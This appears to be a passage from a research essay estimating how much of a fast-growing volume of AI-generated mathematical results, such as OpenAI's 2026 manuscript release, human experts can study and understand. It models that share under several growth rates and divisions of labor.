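OpenAI's zeta result is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, while the full hypothesis lowers that bound to 1/2. Before the release, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region next to the line where the real part is 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called the new bound an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" proving without the full hypothesis.

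Four days after the release, Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarized the argument in about 30 pages and lowered the limit to 0.874957. In the original proof, the limit B depends on a parameter ℓ, which controls the combined size of a set of primes that the argument selects:

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4

OpenAI's proof uses ℓ = 1/6, which gives B = 7/8. A larger ℓ would give a better limit, but other terms in the argument stop working if ℓ is too large. Liu increased ℓ by 1/10,000, which lowers B to 0.874975, and then adjusted two other parameters to get the final figure. Liu also proved that no choice of these parameters can improve on that figure without stronger estimates.

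The improvement is tiny, but finding it required knowing where 7/8 comes from and what prevents a lower limit. OpenAI's Codex helped draft the paper and search for better limits, and Anthropic's Claude helped check the work, so we can't tell from the paper how much Liu could explain without them.

Other researchers soon built on the result. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refines it, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends it and cites several more papers from October. People can also use the result without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 limit as a hypothesis, so its theorem holds even if OpenAI's proof is wrong.

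The Riemann proof of November 20 then made all these limits for the zeta function obsolete. A result on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a thin needle needs to turn, also became obsolete. The October 6 manuscripts covered four dimensions, and on October 26 OpenAI announced a proof for any number of dimensions, according to Hindustan Times. The methods in the earlier papers may still be useful, but experts who expect a stronger theorem within weeks have good reason to put off studying the current one.

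### The other families

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest attempt to find useful ideas in the release. It covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous. An AI system read each family, picked out up to three new techniques and searched for earlier versions of them. A later review checked the theorem statements and some of the arguments, but not the full proofs. Xie also used a lemma from one family to obtain a new theorem about how large certain computer circuits must be. The proof will appear in a separate paper.

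Xie's survey is a guide for future readers and doesn't show that anyone understands the 38 families. Its caveats suggest which families will be understood last. One manuscript claims to settle a question about high-dimensional spheres and requires about 1,700 lines of calculations. It has a section on reproducing the work but includes no code. In another family, three papers on operator algebras share the same construction, so a single flaw could invalidate all three.

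Information theorists also examined two of OpenAI's manuscripts as case studies in *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026). Together with those on matrix multiplication, the zeta function and the circuit lemma, outside experts have closely studied about five families of manuscripts. Five is a minimum, since specialists have surely read others without publishing. Even on the high estimate, experts had time to understand more than half of the release in eight weeks, but unless they read a great many more manuscripts privately, they understood far less than that.

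One would expect this result if study capacity is only an upper limit. Mathematicians had other work to do, and many who read the release chose the same few results. The two most studied results both concerned famous problems and had Lean proofs, and people at OpenAI had edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. Most of the other manuscripts did not concern famous problems and had not been edited in this way.

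### Unreadable papers and good citations

Many mathematicians complained about the writing. Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae. At a meeting of leading mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on October 29, many criticized how AI companies had handled their results.

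Others had a better impression. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Calegari posted a digest of several of the number theory results within two days. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics. Xie's survey, by contrast, lists "rediscovery without citation" among the patterns in the papers, but Pasten and Xie looked at different papers, and the quality clearly varied.

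OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and says it will improve the exposition in future releases. The description is honest, but releasing the manuscripts in this form leaves readers to do the work of making them clear. Lee asks who should have to do that work. On the high estimate, if clearer writing halved the time needed to study the manuscripts, it would save 108 full-time years. OpenAI could edit each manuscript once, while every reader of a badly written one has to work through it separately. The critics are right about the exposition even if every theorem is correct.

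Andrew Sutherland of MIT also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help experts decide what to study, since a method that solved one problem and failed on twenty similar ones is probably less useful than one that solved all of them.

### Errors

Within days, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4 percent). thezvi (2026) argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. This argument would be stronger if people had read most of the manuscripts closely.

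Closer checking finds more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports on eleven OpenAI preprints, some of which may not belong to this release. An AI refereeing system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each, which experts confirmed, but all the main conclusions survived revision. It therefore seems reasonable to expect, as Sutherland does, that most of the proofs will turn out to be correct or fixable and that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. The risk is greatest for the 58 percent without Lean proofs. The Lean proofs for the other 42 percent are evidence of correctness but not of understanding.

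### Workshops and funding

The main organized effort to study the results is a program the Simons Foundation announced with Anthropic and OpenAI on October 15. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) gives the total as $15 million in funding and resources, including $5 million from each company. The foundation will choose what to support, partly through an open call for proposals. The money can pay for workshops where researchers evaluate recent AI-assisted results, which OpenAI said include its own.

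OpenAI had also promised workshops, conferences and special programs in its October 6 announcement. It gave no dates, according to Infobae, and mathematicians thought understanding all the material could take months or years.

If a full-time year of an expert's work cost $150,000, $15 million would pay for 100 years of work, which is between the low and high estimates. The program will cover less than that, because part of the commitment is computing and access to AI models, and some of the money will go to learning new tools and setting standards. Funding mostly pays existing experts to study these results instead of doing something else, because it doesn't create new experts in the short term. Workshops could still save time by bringing together people who each understand a different piece.

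### A similar release in medicine

The economist Kevin Bryan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks AI companies should now do the same for medicine, cancer research and batteries as fast as possible. A release of 372 medical hypotheses would be very different, because a mathematical manuscript contains all the evidence for its theorem, while a hypothesis about a drug still has to be tested. If each test required a trial with 200 patients, doctors would need to recruit 74,400 people. Verified findings would arrive over years, so experts would have longer to study each one.

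The estimate of 14 to 216 years, the early error rate and the speed of the follow-up work therefore can't simply carry over to fields that depend on experiments. People extended the result on matrices by the next day, but nobody could extend a drug trial to new patients that quickly. Readers would also have to judge how the researchers chose the patients and took the measurements, which a Lean proof can't check. Readers would probably still crowd around a few famous results, since Chu and Evans found similar crowding in citations across many sciences.

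Experts in such a field would also have to decide whether to read the hypotheses before or after their trials. If one hypothesis in ten passed its trial, anyone who studied all 372 beforehand would spend 90 percent of the time on ideas that turned out to be wrong. Waiting for the trials would avoid most of that, but somebody would still have to read enough of the hypotheses to decide which ones to test.

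## Which divisions of labor could hold the understood share

Mathematicians probably had enough hours to study the October manuscripts, because that was a single release. In later years, the understood share depends on how fast machine output and the number of experts grow. The table combines the three growth rates for machine output with a 4.4 percent yearly rise in the number of experts. It assumes that study capacity equals output today, so the understood share starts at 100 percent. It also assumes that study time, the effort spent on coordination and the number of readers per result stay the same. In the last row, results grow as fast as the 25-fold estimate of AI research effort, which is a common assumption but unlikely to hold.

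| Case | Yearly growth in output | Halving time | Share falls below 10% after | Share falls below 1% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3-fold | 3.2 years | 10.5 years | 21 years |
| Middle | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| High | 5-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Results grow as fast as effort | 25-fold | 2.6 months | 9 months | 17 months |

In the middle case, the growth gap is ln 2.8 − ln 1.044 = 1.030 − 0.043 = 0.987 a year. The understood share halves every ln 2 / 0.987 = 0.70 years, or about 8 months. It falls to 10 percent after ln 10 / 0.987 = 2.3 years and to 1 percent after twice as long. As a check, after 2.3 years output is about 11 times its starting level and the number of experts is 1.1 times, so the experts can study a tenth of the results.

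A field with spare capacity can keep up for longer. Mathematicians could study about 4 to 57 releases like October's a year, depending on how long the manuscripts take to read. If they received one such release in the first year and output grew fivefold annually, the understood share would fall below 10 percent after 2.3 to 4.1 years, between early 2029 and late 2030. The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs arrived within seven weeks of the October release, so a starting rate of one release a year is probably too low.

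### The input that changes the answer most

The exponent θ, which converts growth in AI research effort into growth in results, has the largest effect on any forecast beyond about two years. Suppose effort grows 8-fold a year. After five years, the understood share is 9 percent if θ is 0.25 and 0.004 percent if θ is 1, a difference of about 2,400-fold. Both values of θ are plausible.

No other input changes the share nearly as much over five years. If the number of experts grew by 3.2 percent a year instead of 4.4, the share would be 6 percent lower. With θ at 0.5, if computing power grew 4.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the share would be about a fifth as large. The two estimates of the hours needed to study the October manuscripts differ by a factor of 15, but that factor doesn't grow with time.

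For a forecast of a year or so, today's ratio of capacity to output matters more than θ, because the effect of θ won't have had time to compound. To predict whether experts will keep up next year, it is therefore more useful to time readers than to measure θ, which matters more for a forecast of 2031.

### What each arrangement buys

The table uses the earlier formula for one-time gains to compare five arrangements with a field in which three experts study each result. It splits the training row into an ambitious target and an absolute limit.

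| Arrangement | Capacity multiplied by | Low | Middle | High | 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per result | 3 | 5.0 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |
| Three experts per result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialists linked by generalists | 1.6 | 2.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years | 0.1 years |
| Mass training, to South Korea's research intensity everywhere | 7.7 | 9.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
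| Mass training, whole labor force | 390 | 27 years | 6.0 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Tenfold cut in study time | 10 | 10.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |

Assigning one expert to each result is the only change a field could make immediately and at no cost, but it works by lowering the standard for counting a result as understood. A result that only one person understands has a 22 percent chance of being lost before a replacement is trained, and until then nobody can tell whether that person has misread it. This approach also fails for very long results. At 200 hours each, the 14 components of the Riemann proof would take an expert with 150 study hours a year almost 19 years to learn.

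Long results therefore need several experts whatever the standard. Dividing the components among 14 people doesn't reduce the total hours, so it doesn't lengthen the times in the table, but it makes the result possible to understand within a career. Raising the requirement from three people to five, for safety, would shorten those times by 2.3 years in the low case and about six months in the middle case.

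The figure for generalists assumes that they cut the time lost to coordination from 50 percent to 20 percent, the two ends of the range estimated earlier. They can't do much more than that. For results that combine distant specialties, capacity hardly grows with the number of experts, so in the low case the understood share of those results halves every 2.6 years instead of every 3.2.

The figures for mass training are too high because they assume new experts are available immediately, when training them takes about 12 years. If every country reached South Korea's research intensity by then, the understood share would be 33 percent instead of 7 percent in the low case, and 0.003 percent instead of 0.0007 percent in the middle case.

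Of the changes that keep the standard as it is and don't put everyone into research, a tenfold cut in study time gains the most time. At 25-fold growth, however, it gains less than nine months, and even putting the entire labor force into research gains about two years. A field that combined one expert per result, generalists, South Korean research intensity and a tenfold cut in study time would multiply its capacity by about 370. That would add 27 years in the low case, six in the middle case and just under four in the high case.

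No division of labor in the table holds the understood share steady at any of the four growth rates, because each raises capacity only once while output keeps growing.

### What would have to hold for a steady share

The understood share stays steady only if the growth gap is zero. That could happen if study time kept falling, output leveled off, producers limited output to the pace of study, or additional AI effort yielded almost no additional results.

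**Study time that keeps falling.** Study time would have to fall by 20 percent a year in the low case and 63 percent in the middle case. There is some reason to hope AI will help. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on machine proofs, cites M. Levent Doğan of Munich, who asks why anyone should expect AI to become excellent at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay also describes Scott Armstrong's view, which Timothy Gowers shares, that mathematicians will need some weeks to understand a machine proof, so understanding will come after the proof instead of before it.

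AI explanations will probably improve a great deal, but readers will still need some time to understand them. Suppose a person needs at least an hour, Thurston's figure for presenting a theorem to an audience, to learn to explain and contest a result. Study time could then fall from 50 hours by a factor of 50 at most, which would give experts up to 18 more years in the low case, four in the middle case and two and a half in the high case.

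Armstrong's wait of a few weeks is harmless as long as results arrive no faster than experts can study them, but it grows if they arrive faster. In the middle case for the 100-expert field, 280 results arrive in the first year after the start, and the experts can study 104 of them. Studying the other 176 would take them more than a year and a half, even if no new results arrived.

There are also signs that machine proofs are harder to learn from than human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared what AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* cite. Citations in different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in the human proofs, and the pattern was stable across models. Euclid is a long way from current research, though, and readers can get used to a stable style. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes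 how human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. A text that presents every step with equal polish is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read, so better writing could make this problem worse.

*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) models knowledge as driving its own growth until obstacles make output level off. One obstacle is heat, which rises with energy production even when the energy is carbon-free. Another is noise, which delays the checking and acceptance of new results. The model measures knowledge by the memory it occupies, so its limits may apply to stored text sooner than to distinct results. Noise would also take up readers' time, reducing study capacity along with output.

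*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives nearer limits. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power and other inputs run short, probably well within a decade. Its conservative scenario begins when AI systems match human researchers and assumes that training runs can't grow any further. In that scenario, better algorithms and more computing power for running AI still multiply research effort ten-million-fold over the following decade.

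With θ at 0.5, that would multiply results about 3,200-fold. If output then stopped growing and the number of experts eventually reached 7.7 times today's, the share would settle at about 0.24 percent. With θ at 0.25, results would grow 56-fold and the share would settle at 14 percent. Leveling off therefore helps only if it happens early. If output grew 1.3-fold a year for a decade and then stopped, the share would fall to 11 percent, then climb to 56 percent over the next 37 years.

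**Journals could accept results only as fast as experts can study them.** *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* proposes that a proof be accepted only after it has been explained. Heidari and Mohseni think that preserving human peer review will require limits on how many papers each author may submit. Journals could enforce both rules. But after five years in the middle case, journals that accepted only what experts could study would reject more than 99 percent of results.

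A limit on publication would raise only the share of *published* results that people understand, because the understood share counts all results produced, including unpublished ones. To keep the understood share from falling, companies would have to run less research, and they have strong incentives not to. AI systems could also keep building on unpublished results, which would be harder for anyone outside the company to examine.

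**Almost no return to AI effort.** If effort grew 25-fold a year and the number of experts grew 4 percent, results would grow no faster than experts only if θ, the exponent on effort, were at most ln 1.04 / ln 25 = 0.012. At that value, a million times as much effort would produce just 18 percent more results. The bottom of the plausible range is 0.25, about 20 times higher. Even in Trammell's pessimistic version of the growth model, where ten million times as much effort raises the rate of progress 13-fold, the average exponent is 0.16. A value near 0.012 is believable only where something other than thinking limits progress.

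### How realistic these conditions are in different fields

In pure mathematics, none of the four conditions looks likely within the next few years. Proofs don't have to wait for a laboratory, and the October and November releases show no sign of output leveling off. Consolidation has been fast for famous results, but the high case requires study time to fall by 79 percent every year. Companies choosing to release less seems the most realistic way for the growth of mathematical output to slow soon.

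Computing is similar, except that many individual problems can be solved completely. In the degree–diameter problem, for example, once someone proves that a network is the largest possible for a given degree and diameter, nobody can improve on it. Output on such a problem must eventually level off, but people can always pose new problems, so this doesn't limit the field as a whole.

Chemistry, materials science and molecular biology are harder to judge because AI systems can direct robots in their laboratories. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026) treats such laboratories as a separate kind of research system, since they carry out experiments as well as plan them. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where laboratories can standardize specimens, procedures and instruments, and less where research depends on unique observations or large facilities. Robots could therefore push standardized laboratory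 work above the low rate. Jedlička cites a Stanford report that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. That growth is close to the low rate, but the count covers papers connected with AI, most of which people presumably wrote. A young science growing at the low rate might hold its share for some years if new theories kept cutting study time.

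A steady share seems realistic for clinical trials. The number of trial reports grew by about 6 percent a year in the three decades to 2010. If that rate continued while the number of experts grew by 4.4 percent a year, study time per report would have to fall by only 1.5 percent a year to keep the share steady. Good reviews could plausibly save that much time. AI systems may well propose drugs far faster than hospitals can test them, but untested proposals don't count as verified findings.

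Astronomy and particle physics depend on a few large instruments, and committees already decide which proposals get time on them. The number of new measurements can't grow much faster than the instruments allow, so extra effort adds very little. But an AI system can analyze archived observations as often as its owners can afford, and the output of those analyses could grow as fast as output in computing. An estimate for astronomy should therefore separate new observations from new analyses.

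### Whether the share is the right target

Heidari and Mohseni accept that the scientific community can't understand everything. They propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

1. *Labeling.* A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
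3. *Building understanding.* Working out why a verified finding holds counts as research, which funders pay for and institutions credit.
4. *Priority.* Researchers first try to explain the findings whose errors would be expensive or difficult to undo, those that support a lot of other work, and those that affect judgments about which questions matter and what results mean for people.

The proposal includes an exception for emergencies, when skipping the work of understanding could save many lives. The exception applies only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the decision is public, and the results get priority for later study.

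These rules leave the growth gap almost unchanged. Funding for explanation could raise study capacity, but only as a one-time gain like those in the table of arrangements. The rules help by directing the available hours to the right results and showing where understanding is missing. Labels would also let analysts count understood results instead of estimating them. Authors might overstate their understanding, but a colleague can test this by asking for an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI, and would let each field decide how large a gap to accept.

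The mathematician Daniel Litt is far more relaxed. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) summarizes an essay in which Litt imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI systems, which leaves mathematicians no new proofs to produce. Litt thinks they would be thrilled and would start reading at once. "The job now is to try to understand things," he told Howlett, so his own work would stay the same.

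In Litt's library, the understood share is always zero, because people can read only finitely many of the infinitely many proofs. But the number of results they understand grows every year. With the usual assumptions, the 100 experts would understand about 1,220 results in their first decade there. If the aim of mathematics is for people to understand more than they did before, the right measure is the total, U, rather than the share.

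The library is an ideal case in two respects. First, every proof in it is correct, whereas Litt says the AI systems in the first round of First Proof, which solved perhaps eight of ten problems, also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Second, nobody uses a book in the library before reading it. Outside the library, engineers and doctors can act on results that no person has understood. The understood share matters because it measures how often that could happen.

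Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, give another reason to look beyond the understood share. They build on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who describes a mathematical practice by its language, its accepted statements, its accepted forms of reasoning, the questions it considers important and its standards. For Kitcher, progress means changing all of these, not just adding statements. The understood share covers only the statements, so a field could keep it at 100 percent without ever finding a better question. Hadari and Koberda argue for sustaining human mathematical traditions for later generations even if mathematics can advance without people. For that purpose, the number of people still learning the subject is a better measure than the share.

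Targeting the understood share could also distort it. Tao warns that AI tools make mathematics especially prone to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being good once people target it. A field told to keep its share above 90 percent could require one reader instead of three, or split easy results into many small ones.

### Counting only the results people rely on

One compromise is to count only the results that people rely on. Tao's account of how mathematicians absorb a theorem gives this some support. After someone proves a theorem, others have to verify it, explain it clearly, accept it into their own work and build it into textbooks. He expects machine-made proofs to pile up before each stage and calls this "proof indigestion". But he expects only key results to reach the textbooks, so most theorems never needed to be widely understood.

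The effect on the estimate depends on how fast the number of relied-on results grows. The table uses the middle case for the 100-expert field, where output rises from 100 results to about 17,200 after five years. It is based on two assumptions. The first is that people start by relying on one result in ten, close to the share of October families (38 of 372) that Xie chose because their problems are famous. The second is that experts can tell which results people rely on and study those first.

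| What counts in year five | Results | Experts can study | Understood share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17,210 | 124 | 0.7% |
| A constant tenth of everything | 1,721 | 124 | 7% |
| Relied-on results, growing 1.3-fold a year from 10 | 37 | 124 | 100% |
| The same 37, each resting on nine other new results | 371 | 124 | 33% |

Counting a constant tenth delays the decline in the share by 2.3 years, the same as a tenfold cut in study time, but the share then falls as fast as before. The third row looks much better because the number of relied-on results grows more slowly than output. That slower growth is plausible where people have to use each result themselves, because the number of people is limited. It is less plausible where AI systems design products using other AI systems' results.

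The last row shows the main difficulty, which is that a person who relies on one result also relies on whatever it rests on, and some of that may come from machines. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) notes that libraries of formal proofs maintained by AI agents grow faster than anyone can read them, and that it isn't clear what it means for a community to know a result none of its members has read. In mathematics, a specialist can at least accept a statement that Lean has checked and study only the argument built on it. A doctor who relies on a machine's analysis of a trial has no equivalent check on how the analysis handled the missing patients.
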